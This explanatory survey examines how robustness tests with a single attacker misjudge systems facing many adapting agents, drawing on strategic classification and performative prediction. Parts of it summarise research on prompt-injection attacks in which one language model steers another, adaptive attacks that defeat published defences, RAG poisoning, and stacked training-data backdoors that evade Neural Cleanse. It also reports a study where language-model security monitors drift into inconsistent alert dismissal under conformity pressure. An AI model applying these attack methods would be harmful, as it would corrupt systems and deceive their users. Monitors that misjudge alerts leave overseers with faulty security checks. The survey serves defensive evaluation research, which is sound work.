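# Evaluating AI robustness when many agents adapt at once

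## Robustness tests with one attacker and with many

In machine learning, robustness means that a system keeps working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word for systems that can withstand attempts to corrupt their training data, fool them with doctored inputs or extract private information. In a robustness test, testers attack a system themselves or program an attacker to do it, then count how often the attack works. Developers run these tests on image classifiers, spam filters, search rankers and AI agents that read other people's documents.

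Most of these tests involve a single attacker and hold everything else fixed. Deployed systems face many agents adapting at once. A search engine ranks pages from millions of site owners, who adjust their pages mostly to sell things rather than to break anything. One applicant's polished résumé competes with other polished résumés. A test with one attacker can give a badly wrong estimate of robustness in these conditions, and the error is not always in the direction a cautious person would guess.

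### The parts of a test

Before an attack, testers write down a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. In Vassilev and colleagues' scheme, an attacker may want to stop other people from using the system, get a particular wrong answer out of it, or extract private data. Access ranges from editing part of the training data to only sending queries and reading the replies. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. White-box attackers are unrealistically well informed, but testers use them because they show the worst case.

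When a company screens résumés with a classifier, the typical "attacker" is an applicant who wants an interview and would not think of herself as an attacker. She can change only her own résumé, and she knows only what friends who applied last year have told her. Tailoring her résumé to pass the screen is a black-box attack on a model that has already been trained.

Testers also set a budget for the attacker, which limits the number of tries, the amount of computing, or how far an input may move from the original. They usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a manipulation gets the outcome the attacker wants.

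Attack success rates are less comparable than they look. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in systems made of several language-model agents, covers 44 works whose main purpose is evaluation. Thirteen compute their own attack success rate, and the unit and the condition for success vary among them. A rate of 60 percent in one benchmark may count a different event from 60 percent in another, so the reviewers want authors to state whether a rate is per message, per agent or per run.

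### Why the attacker has to adapt

A weak test replays a fixed list of old attacks. Defences tend to do well on such lists because their designers have usually seen the list or something like it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences, with success rates above 90 percent for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

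*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows how much of this comes from adjusting during the attack. It has 21 scenarios in which a language model, the defender, does an office task such as assessing a vendor or summarizing reviews of a paper. The attacker, also a language model, controls one piece of text that the defender reads. A program then checks the output. In the vendor scenario, the attack succeeds if the attacker's chosen vendor gets a security score of at least 70. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's reply after each one, while the defender starts every round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for 945 battles in all.

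If only the first round counts, the attack success rate is 0.0 percent against Opus, 0.0 against GPT-5.4 and 1.0 against Gemini. Over 15 rounds it is 7.9, 9.5 and 16.8 percent, and the curve was still rising when the rounds ran out. (The abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference's own site has slightly different figures for the 15 rounds, 8.3 to 19.0 percent.)

An attacker with 15 attempts is more likely to succeed than one with a single attempt, even without learning anything between attempts, so the comparison alone doesn't show that adaptation caused the higher success rate. A control experiment on three of the scenarios provides strong, though not conclusive, evidence that it did. Attackers with 15 attempts won 13 of 36 battles when they could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't.

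Other choices in the protocol also affect the results. In a separate experiment, giving the defender a memory cut the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. Rescoring the same battles from the main experiment with a broader rule, which looks for forbidden text anywhere in the output, raises the total from 108 successes to 152. Any attack success rate therefore depends on the system, the attacker, the budget and the scoring rule.

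Some researchers let the defence adapt as well. In *Adversarial Markov Games*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish an attack that a person has configured to get round a known defence from one that keeps retuning itself as the defence responds. They train attacker and defender against each other. This is a more demanding test than one with a fixed defence, but it still involves only one attacker and one defender.

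### Many attackers, one at a time

The next step is to use more attackers. Jain and colleagues pooled the successes of their three attacking models and got 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct winning inputs as the best single attacker found, but the pooled results came from three times as many battles.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, tested each of their simulated robots against 2,328 learned attackers, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. The robots learn to run or hop by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The attacker alters a robot's sensor readings, within a fixed bound, to make it stumble. In the variant called PA-AD, the attacker learns which movement would hurt the robot most at each moment, then computes the false reading that pushes the robot towards that movement. How well the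 attacker learns depends on its training settings, so the researchers tried 432 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, which gave 1,296 PA-AD attackers per robot. The rest were of two other kinds.

When the researchers picked out the strongest 5 percent of attacker settings against each of six defences, the six lists overlapped very little. An attacker tuned to beat one defence is often weak against another, so testing with a small set of attackers can make a robot look more robust than it is. Average scores can also mislead. One robot had the best average score across attackers but still failed catastrophically against a few of them. The researchers therefore prefer to report the worst score, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers.

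The researchers tested the attackers one at a time against a robot that did not change, so this was still not a population test. Each attacker's score would have been the same without the other 1,295.

Let *u*(*a*, *b*, *f*) be what a party gets when it takes action *a*, everyone else takes actions *b*, and the system follows rule *f*. A one-attacker test holds *b* and *f* at their ordinary values and searches for an *a* that raises *u*. Running 1,296 attackers makes the search over *a* more thorough. A population test also lets *b* change, and lets *f* change if the system learns from its inputs.

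Tests of AI agents often use a poor search for attacks and leave out the other agents that the tested agent would interact with. These are separate faults, and using a better attacker fixes only the first. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy, and that well-known benchmarks examine agents in isolation even when the threat spreads through a network of agents.

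### What a population adds

One addition is the composition of the population. Parties differ in what they want and in how much effort or money a manipulation takes them, and most mean no harm. For example, a shop owner who rewrites her product page so that a chatbot will recommend it is not trying to break the chatbot. Testing with a worst-case attacker shows which manipulations are possible, but not how many people will find them worthwhile. That depends on how these efforts, expenses and aims vary across the population, which is where strategic classification starts (see "Theory: many people adapting independently to a decision rule"). Evaluators of multi-agent systems mostly leave this variation out. Of the 44 works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 fix the list of participants before the run begins.

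When agents interact, each one's result depends on what the others do. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) demonstrates this on a small scale. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, acted as security monitors that either escalate an alert or dismiss it. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived. An agent deciding alone treated them almost alike, with dismissal probabilities 0.043 apart. The researchers then paired agents at random within a group of 12 and let each remember its last five encounters. Although there was no attacker, the two dismissal probabilities ended up 0.28 apart, and in the opposite order.

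The size of that effect shouldn't carry much weight. The experimenters created the pressure to conform with a prompt that rewarded agents for matching their partners, and the gap almost vanished once agents could read each other's reasons. Even so, nobody could have predicted the 0.28 from the tests of single agents.

However, the group does not cause every failure that occurs in it. Yang and colleagues separate failures that would happen anyway, failures that interaction makes worse, and failures that appear only once the agents are combined. To tell the first two apart, a tester needs a matched run with one agent. Six of the 21 works where that comparison made sense included it. The rest show that an attack on a group succeeded, but not whether the group contributed to that success.

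Many agents can also affect a system through feedback over time. The operator may retrain the system on data that people have already adapted to, as when a spam filter learns from last month's mail. Performative prediction is the study of that loop. Or the system may stay the same while people copy whatever worked. Jain and colleagues replayed the message sequences from 62 winning battles word for word, although copying wasn't their subject. Against the same model, the sequences worked again in 125 of 186 trials, about two-thirds. Against a different model, they worked in 44 of 372, about 12 percent. So someone who copies an attack without understanding it can still expect it to work, provided that everyone faces the same model. Each battle in the benchmark stops at the first success, which is about when copying would start.

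### Four terms from economics

A best response is the action that serves a party best, given the system's rule and what everyone else does. If all your colleagues drive to work at eight, your best response may be to leave at seven, but if they all switch to seven, it may be to leave at eight.

An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. It can still be bad for everyone in it. When all the spectators at a football match are standing, for example, anyone who sits down alone can't see the match, even though everyone would see just as well, and more comfortably, if they all sat.

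An externality is an effect of one party's action on others that the party does not pay for. For example, one more car on a full motorway delays every car behind it, but its driver does not compensate the other drivers.

The adoption rate is the share of parties in a system who use a given manipulation or optimization method. If 30 of 100 job applicants have a chatbot write their cover letter, the adoption rate is 30 percent.

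In a one-attacker test, an adaptive attacker looks for a best response to the rule alone, while no one else adapts. The test therefore measures how much an attacker gains from a manipulation when almost no one else uses it. That gain can be larger or smaller when 30 or 90 percent of agents use the same manipulation.

### Too high or too low

Testing with one attacker can overstate a threat when places are limited, because the gains cancel if everyone uses the same method. Suppose a company ranks 100 applicants by a computed score and interviews the top ten, and stuffing a résumé with the right keywords adds five points. A tester who does this to one résumé may see it rise from 30th place to eighth, and will report a serious weakness. If all 100 applicants do it, everyone gains five points and the ranking doesn't change.

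Something similar happens in AI search systems that fetch documents before answering. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that one method of planting false documents succeeded 84 percent of the time when used alone, but only 12 percent of the time when rivals were promoting other answers. An earlier study, *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021), reports that each attacker's success rate also drops when several tamper with the same training data. It also found that attackers who respond by tampering more aggressively undermine one another's attacks.

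The company could instead interview everyone who scores above 70. Keywords would still add five points, but one applicant's success would no longer take a place from another, so the harm would add up. If 20 weak applicants would otherwise score between 65 and 70 and all of them use the trick, the company holds 20 interviews it didn't want, while the tester counted only one.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2024) examines defences against several backdoors at once. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in training images so that the finished model mislabels any picture containing it. Researchers had previously tested defences against one backdoor at a time. With six or seven kinds planted at once, the attacks succeeded despite existing defences an average of 64 percent of the time on a standard set of small photographs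 and 84 percent on a set of traffic signs.

Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence, searches for a category of image that is unusually easy to trigger compared with the typical category. It assumes that a backdoored category will stand out, which held only when there was one attacker. When attackers plant backdoors in enough categories, the typical category becomes easy to trigger too. The attacks can also depend on each other. A single-pixel trigger had no effect on the traffic-sign model by itself, but worked more than 90 percent of the time when the other attacks were present.

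Much of the contrast with the search experiment probably comes from whether the attackers' goals conflict. In the search experiment, several parties competed over one answer. Alex and colleagues gave every attack its own target category and never marked the same image twice, so their attackers had little to compete over.

Copying also increases the total number of successful attacks, but the attack success rate doesn't measure this increase. Suppose a phishing trick gets past a mail filter one time in ten. If ten people each send one such message, about one gets through, and if ten thousand people copy the trick and do the same, about a thousand get through, though the attack success rate is 10 percent in both cases.

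The result of a single test can also be too high for some people and too low for others. If 99 of the 100 applicants for the company's ten interview slots add the keywords, each of them spends an evening on it and gains almost nothing. The one applicant who left her résumé alone was seventh on merit but drops out of the top ten. Her loss is an externality of the others' changes, and a tester who tracks only whether manipulators succeed will miss it.

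## Theory: many people adapting independently to a decision rule

In the simplest theory of an adapting population, people respond to the rule and not to each other. Think of a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is high enough, so that one applicant's loan doesn't use up another's. In the notation of the previous section, a person's payoff *u*(*a*, *b*, *f*) no longer depends on *b*, the actions of everyone else. The number of adapters still matters, because the bank's mistakes add up and because a bank that sees many people adapting will change its rule, *f*. (Adapters who get in each other's way, or help each other, come in "Theory: adapters who compete or coordinate".)

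### A rule, a cost and a response

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects spend money or effort changing their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard model and opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child will do at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the number counts can buy books that nobody reads.

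The model is a game with two moves. First the institution publishes a rule *f*, which gives each possible set of features either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Then each person, who starts with features *x*, picks new features *x*′ to maximize

*f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′),

where *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of getting from *x* to *x*′. Staying put is free. Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so a rejected person moves only if she can reach acceptance for less than 2, and she takes the cheapest way there. Someone whom the rule already accepts does nothing.

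The institution wants its decisions to match the right answer for each person's original features. Gaming therefore never makes anyone more deserving in this model, just as unread books don't make a child better at school. The best rule is whichever is most accurate after everyone has responded to it. Economists call this kind of interaction, where one side commits to a move and the other reacts, a Stackelberg game.

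For some cost functions, the best rule is easy to find. Suppose that every set of features has a value, such as the price of a book collection, and that the cost of changing features is the increase in value, or zero if the value falls. The institution can then rank people by value and choose a cutoff, deciding only how far to raise it to allow for gaming. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that learns this cutoff from examples. For arbitrary cost functions, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

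They also tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. It beat a standard classifier that ignores gaming, even when there was only a little gaming or the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong costs. However, the gaming was simulated, and the researchers describe their cost figures as rather arbitrary. The amount of gaming also refers only to how far each simulated person can move. Everyone who would gain from moving does so, so the adoption rate never varies.

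### Self-interested opponents and worst-case attackers

In many one-attacker tests, the attacker gains from any mistake the system makes. But no loan applicant gains when the bank turns down a good customer, and applicants who will repay want the bank to judge them correctly.

*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much this difference matters for image classifiers. The opponent may alter an image within a small fixed bound, which takes the place of an explicit cost. A worst-case attacker chooses the alteration that reduces accuracy the most, while a strategic opponent chooses the one that maximizes a utility *u*(*y*, *ŷ*), where *y* is the true category and *ŷ* is the classifier's prediction. For instance, someone who tampers with road signs to disrupt traffic gains more if the classifier mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign than if it mistakes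 one turning restriction for another. The worst-case attacker is the extreme case in which every wrong prediction has a utility of 1.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on images that a worst-case attacker has altered. This makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. On unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a common set of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary classifier labelled 93.1 percent correctly, and an adversarially trained one labelled 79.8 percent correctly.

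Against a worst-case attacker, the adversarially trained classifier was right 45.5 percent of the time. Ehrenberg and colleagues then tested it against opponents who wanted one particular wrong answer for each category. Its accuracy averaged 69.9 percent, ranging from 59.8 to 77.3 percent depending on which answers the opponent wanted. The worst-case test therefore underestimated the classifier's accuracy against these opponents by 14 to 32 percentage points.

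Developers who know what their opponents want can train for that instead. In one case, the opponents gained only from drastic errors, such as the classifier mistaking an animal for a vehicle. Training against this family of opponents gave 73.4 percent accuracy against the worst of them, compared with 67.4 percent for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images was also about five points higher. But against a worst-case attacker, the specially trained classifier's accuracy was only 33.4 percent, 12 points lower than the adversarially trained one's. Mixing other opponents into the training helped, but it never protected against the worst-matched opponent as well as adversarial training did.

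A worst-case test gives a lower bound on accuracy, which can be far below the accuracy when people adapt in their own interest. Estimating the gap requires knowing what people want, and a wrong guess leads to large errors.

### One cutoff with few, half or all adapting

To see how the number of people adapting matters, suppose a bank's applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those with 60 or more deserve a loan because they will repay it. Anyone can add up to 10 points by moving debts between accounts, which doesn't affect whether they repay. Adding more than 10 would cost more than the loan is worth.

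Suppose the bank sets its cutoff at 60. If a single applicant with 55 points games her score, the bank makes one bad loan, which is negligible. If everyone adapts, all the applicants between 50 and 60 get loans, and a tenth of the bank's decisions are wrong.

One in six of the undeserving applicants is close enough to the cutoff to succeed. As long as the bank doesn't change its rule, the total harm is this rate times the number of people who try, as with the copied phishing trick in the previous section.

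That changes if the bank responds by raising the cutoff to 70. If everyone adapts, all applicants with 60 or more can reach the new cutoff and nobody else can, so every decision is right. But the applicants between 60 and 70, a quarter of the deserving, now have to game their scores to get loans they would otherwise have got without doing so.

Social burden is a measure of this harm. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, write it as

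Burden(*f*) = E[ min *c*(*x*, *x*′) such that *f* accepts *x*′ | the person is deserving ],

that is, the average over deserving people of the least they would have to spend to be accepted. With a cutoff of 70, a deserving applicant needs somewhere between 0 and 10 extra points, and the average is 1.25. As *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), by Braverman and Garg, points out, social burden counts the effort a person would need even if she never makes it. If half of the deserving applicants don't bother, the social burden is still 1.25 points, though the effort people actually spend is half as much, and some of those who didn't bother go without a loan.

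What if only some people adapt? Let *s* be the share of applicants who do, chosen at random, and let the cutoff *t* be anywhere from 60 to 70. The percentage of wrong decisions is

*s*(70 − *t*) + (1 − *s*)(*t* − 60).

The *s* term counts undeserving people who adapt and are accepted, and the 1 − *s* term counts deserving people who don't adapt and are rejected.

| Share adapting | Wrong decisions at cutoff 60 | at cutoff 65 | at cutoff 70 |
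|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| A quarter | 2.5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Half | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Three quarters | 7.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| All | 10% | 5% | 0% |

If half the applicants adapt, every cutoff from 60 to 70 misclassifies 5 percent of all applicants. Raising the cutoff within that range replaces bad loans with an equal number of unfair rejections. The best cutoff is 60 when fewer than half adapt and 70 when more than half do. The error rate at the best cutoff is highest when the population is evenly split, so a mixed population is harder to deal with than one in which everybody games the system.

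The numbers are this neat because the scores are evenly spread and the adapters are a random sample. The conflict also arises without those assumptions, because the bank has to use one cutoff for two groups that need different ones, and it can't tell who is in which group.

### Retraining on data that people have changed

Few institutions work out the best cutoff in advance. They usually retrain their model on recent data and hope it catches up with how people have adapted. One of the main questions in performative prediction, the study of this feedback loop, is whether retraining eventually stops changing the model.

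Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, sum up the whole population in one function. If the institution uses a model with settings *θ*, the people it then sees are a sample from a distribution *D*(*θ*). They call *D* the distribution map. It covers every way in which people might react to the model, so strategic classification is a special case. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about:

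PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the data that result from deploying it, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An institution with a stable model therefore sees nothing in its data that would make it switch, but a better model may still exist, because deploying a different model would change the data.

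Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics fits a bank that charges higher interest to customers it thinks will default, which makes them more likely to default. The bank forecasts a default rate of ½ + *θ* for its riskier customers, and their true rate is ½ + *μ* + *εθ*, where *ε* is the strength of the effect. (For the safer customers, the plus signs become minus signs.) The stable model has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − *ε*) and the optimal one has *θ* = *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

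If *μ* and *ε* are both 0.2, the stable model forecasts that 75 percent of the riskier customers will default, and 75 percent do. The optimal model forecasts 83 percent, and 77 percent default. It overestimates the rate, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 compared with 0.188) because it pushes more of these customers into default, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. "Optimal" here refers only to the bank's forecasts, and the optimal model can leave customers worse off.

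Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the population, meaning that two models a distance *d* apart produce data at most *εd* apart. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. The number *γ* measures strong convexity, meaning that the loss is shaped like a bowl with a curvature of at least *γ* everywhere. The number *β* measures smoothness, and limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes.

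The idea of the proof is to follow two models through one round of retraining:

1. The models start a distance *d* apart, so their data differ by at most *εd*.
2. By smoothness, the slopes of their average losses then differ by at most *βεd*.
3. In a bowl with a curvature of at least *γ*, a change in slope of that size moves the lowest point by at most *βεd*/*γ*. The lowest point is the retrained model.

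The two new models are therefore at most *εβ*/*γ* times as far apart as the old ones. If this factor is less than 1, the gap shrinks every round, and retraining converges to the same stable model wherever it started. If the loss also can't change too abruptly with the data, every optimal model lies close to the stable one, and closer still when the sensitivity is lower.

None of the conditions can simply be dropped. For instance, Perdomo and colleagues give a loss with no curvature for which retraining flips the model's parameter between 1 and −1 forever, however insensitive the population is.

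The number of adapters enters through the sensitivity. Suppose that a shopping site favours product pages that mention the search term about *θ* times, and that it resets *θ* every month to the current average. Sellers who don't adapt mention the term 10 times on average. Those who do adapt add *k* = 2 mentions for each one in the current target. If a share *s* of sellers adapt, then

*θ*(*t*+1) = 10 + *s* · *k* · *θ*(*t*).

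Taking the average minimizes squared error, for which *γ*/*β* is 1, and the sensitivity is *sk*. So the theorem guarantees convergence when fewer than half of the sellers adapt.

With 1 percent of sellers adapting, the target settles near 10.2, and the site's operators would hardly notice. With 25 percent it settles at 20. With 60 percent it never settles, rising from 10 to 22, 36, 54 and 74 in the first four months. Nothing in the retraining itself would stop the sellers, though real sellers would stop before their pages became unreadable.

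Scaling up the result of a small test badly underestimates how far the target rises when many sellers adapt. If 1 percent of sellers raise the target by 0.2, a tester might expect 25 percent to raise it by about 5, but they actually raise it by 10. For 60 percent, the same method predicts a rise of about 12, but the target rises without limit. A one-attacker test misses this because each seller who adapts raises the target that every other adapting seller responds to the next month.

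*Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports using the share this way. It studies a model that many separate organizations or devices train together, where each one's data may react to the model more or less strongly. The condition for convergence depends on the weighted average of these sensitivities. If a share *s* of sellers has a sensitivity of *k* and the rest have zero, the average is *sk*, as in the example.

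Perdomo and colleagues also ran a simulation using real credit records for 18,357 people. The simulated people responded to each new model by adjusting three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when their sensitivity to the model was low, and diverged when it was high. A slower method, which retrains in small steps, also converged at low sensitivities, even though none of these was low enough to meet the theorem's condition for that method. Breaking the condition is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a system will be unstable.

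More recent work avoids the condition by accepting a weaker form of stability. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo about no-regret algorithms, which are learning methods whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If an institution runs one of these and then picks at random from all the models it has used, the result is approximately stable, however the population reacts. Some form of stability is therefore almost always achievable, though the models may still be inaccurate or burdensome for the people they are used to judge.

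### People who adapt imperfectly, or not at all

The people adapting in the models so far are perfectly informed and perfectly rational. Jagadeesan and colleagues raise three objections to basing models on this assumption.

To begin with, it implies a strange distribution of scores. If everyone in the bank example responds to a cutoff of 70, there will be a crowd at exactly 70 and nobody between 60 and 70. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that perfectly rational agents always produce such a jump, unless they don't respond at all. There is still an empty stretch below the cutoff if raising a score is harder for some people than for others, or if people slightly overshoot the cutoff. Most of the real score distributions they looked at have no such jump (see "People and firms gaming real scoring systems").

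They also show that stable rules disappear as soon as some people don't adapt. To see why, suppose the bank in the example retrains after every batch of applicants and, as the theory assumes, learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

If everyone adapts to a cutoff of 60, none of the people who score exactly 60 deserve a loan, so the bank raises the cutoff slightly. People adapt to the new cutoff, and the bank raises it again. Each time, the group scoring exactly at the cutoff includes a few more people who deserve a loan. At 65, half of them do, and the bank gains nothing by raising the cutoff further. This rule is stable, but 5 percent of its decisions are wrong, whereas the optimal cutoff of 70 would get them all right.

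Now suppose that only half adapt. As the cutoff rises, the bank sees more and more honest applicants just below it who would have repaid. At about 63.3, lowering the cutoff to 60 looks better than raising it further, so the bank lowers it. The adapters then return to 60 as well, and the cutoff starts rising again.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that retraining keeps cycling in this way whenever a random fraction of people, however small, never adapts. In their simulation of 100,000 people, the swings were substantial even when nearly everyone adapted. A theory whose conclusions change completely when a few people don't adapt is not much use for predicting what retraining will do.

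Jagadeesan and colleagues' third objection is about social burden. They compare all models of behaviour in which nobody spends more on gaming than acceptance is worth to them, and anyone accepted at one cutoff would also be accepted at a lower one. When people are judged on a single score, and under some mild technical assumptions, assuming perfect rationality leads to the highest optimal cutoff of these models, and so to the highest social burden. In the bank example, a bank that assumes perfect rationality sets the cutoff at 70 however people actually behave. They conclude that an institution choosing among plausible models of behaviour shouldn't pick the one that puts the greatest burden on the people it judges.

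This is a moral argument, so it can't show how people behave. A bank whose applicants all game their scores will make many bad loans if it assumes otherwise. But the argument does shift the burden of proof, so an institution that sets a high cutoff because "everyone games it" should have evidence that they do.

As a replacement, Jagadeesan and colleagues propose noisy response. Each person still best-responds, but perceives the rule *θ* with a small random error. Some people stop just short of the cutoff, others overshoot, and others wrongly conclude that the cutoff is out of reach. This smooths out the crowd at the cutoff and fills the gap below it. There is then always at least a locally stable rule, one that no small adjustment would obviously improve, even when some people never adapt.

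The optimal cutoff and the social burden are also lower than with perfect rationality, and in simulations they keep falling as the errors get bigger. When the errors are very small, the model is almost the same as the standard one. An institution could estimate the size of the errors by asking a sample of people what they think the rule is, without first trying out a bad rule on everybody.

People depart from the standard model through bias as well as random error. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model three biases from behavioural economics: people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, judge outcomes relative to what they expected, and exaggerate small chances. Lv and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier that expects rational gaming can then fail. In over-defence, it raises the bar against gaming that never happens, and turns down deserving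 people who thought it wasn't worth trying. In under-defence, anxious people change more than a rational person would, and some undeserving ones get past a bar that was high enough only for rational gaming.

On six datasets, classifiers designed for rational agents were 5.5 to 8.4 percentage points less accurate when the simulated agents were biased. On the credit data, accuracy fell from 76.1 to 69.5 percent when all the agents were biased, and to 72.1 percent when a fifth were rational and the rest biased. A classifier designed for those biases was 82.4 percent accurate with biased agents and 79.1 percent accurate with the mixture.

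The comparison favours the new classifier because the simulated agents had the kinds of bias it was designed to handle. The drop in the old classifier's accuracy is more informative, since it shows that a wrong assumption about how people respond can lower accuracy by several points even when the assumption about what they want is right.

### Rules that discourage honesty, and rules that people can't see

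Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, drop the standard model's assumption that nothing people do changes what they deserve. In their model, each person decides whether to comply, for example by following a safety code, at a cost that only she knows. The institution then rewards or punishes each person based on a score that is higher on average for those who complied.

Complying is worthwhile if it costs less than

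*r* × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

where *r* is the value of the reward, the true positive rate is the share of compliers who get it, and the false positive rate is the share of non-compliers who get it. If 90 percent of compliers and 30 percent of non-compliers get a reward worth $100, complying is worth $60. The rule therefore determines how many people comply, as well as how well the institution can tell who did.

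Penn and Patty prove that the best rule is always a single cutoff, though sometimes it rewards the people below the cutoff. This can make sense for an institution that cares only about accuracy, because rewarding low scores discourages compliance, and when hardly anyone complies, the institution can be right about almost everyone by punishing almost everyone. If people can also fake compliance easily, the best rule may instead be to reward only a middle band of scores, or only the scores outside it.

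They also identify goals that prevent a rule from discouraging compliance, such as requiring that a minimum share of the people rewarded actually complied. This matters for testing because a rule that works by making people behave worse could get the top score if the test measures only accuracy after everyone has adapted.

Hardt and colleagues were sceptical that an institution could avoid gaming by keeping its rule secret, since rules leak and people can work them out from past decisions. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) show in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* that secrecy can make things worse.

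In their model people arrive one at a time, and the institution updates its rule as it goes. People can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as university applicants may know the cutoffs from previous years. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each year counts *γ* times as much as the year after it. (This *γ* has nothing to do with the curvature of a loss.)

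Shao and colleagues compare the institution's guaranteed limit on mistakes with and without secrecy. Depending on the case, secrecy multiplies that limit by 1/(1 − *γ*), or by the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same. If last year's rule counts 90 percent as much as this year's, *γ* is 0.9 and 1/(1 − *γ*) is 10.

People who misjudge a secret decision rule may change their features even when this doesn't help them, so the institution often can't tell what a rejected applicant's original features were. When the rule is public, rejected applicants have usually left their features alone, and the institution can learn from those features.

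These are worst-case results for institutions that don't randomize, and they assume applicants arrive in the order that is hardest for the institution. A bank that keeps its formula secret may well make fewer mistakes than one that publishes it. But secrecy doesn't guarantee this, because applicants will still adapt to whatever they believe the formula is.

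## Theory: adapters who compete or coordinate

The bank in the previous section lent to everyone who passed its cutoff, so no applicant had to care what the others did. In many real systems, a person's payoff *u*(*a*, *b*, *f*), in the notation of the first section, does depend on *b*, the actions of everyone else. For example, parents who buy unread books to impress an admissions office drive up the price of books for one another, and they also compete for a limited number of places.

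### People who raise one another's costs

Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Classification with Externalities*, add this dependence to the standard model. Someone who starts with features *x* and reports features *x*′ now has the utility

*g* · *f*(*x*′) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) − *T*.

Here *f* gives a score rather than a yes or no, *g* is what each point of score is worth to her, and *c* is her own cost. The new term *T* is the total harm other people's choices do to her. Each other person adds an amount *t*, which depends on what she and that person do.

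The harm can take several forms. If two pupils from one school falsely claim to be top of the class, the university may not notice, but if twenty do, it will probably audit them. Only the pupils who lied need to fear the audit. In other cases honest people suffer too. Some countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in thinly populated areas, and newcomers who don't mean to stay push up rents there for those who do. (Canada has such a policy, and the share who stay has been as low as 39 percent in one province.)

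To see what the extra term does, suppose 100 families are buying books for show. Each shelf is worth $120 to a family in better admission prospects. Buying *m* shelves costs 10*m*² dollars at ordinary prices, plus a surcharge of 40*m* dollars for each shelf that the other families buy on average. A family that games alone buys six shelves and gains $360. If all 100 families game, each buys two shelves and gains $40, so a test with only one attacker would overestimate each family's gain by a factor of nine.

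Finding the equilibrium of a game with many players is often hard. It is easier here because the harm is symmetric, meaning that any two families harm each other equally. Hossain and colleagues prove that symmetric harms produce a potential game, in which a single function Φ tracks everybody's incentives:

Φ = everyone's gains − everyone's own costs − the harm *t* for each pair, counted once.

When one family changes its order, the only terms of Φ that change are that family's gain, its cost and the harm in the pairs it belongs to. These terms also make up the family's utility, so Φ and that utility change by the same amount. If families take turns choosing their best responses, Φ keeps rising towards a point where no family can raise it alone, which is an equilibrium.

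But Φ differs from the families' total welfare because it subtracts the harm between each pair once, while total welfare subtracts it twice, once for each family. That is why self-interested families buy too many books. Each family would be $72 better off if they all stopped at 1.2 shelves, but then every family would want to buy more.

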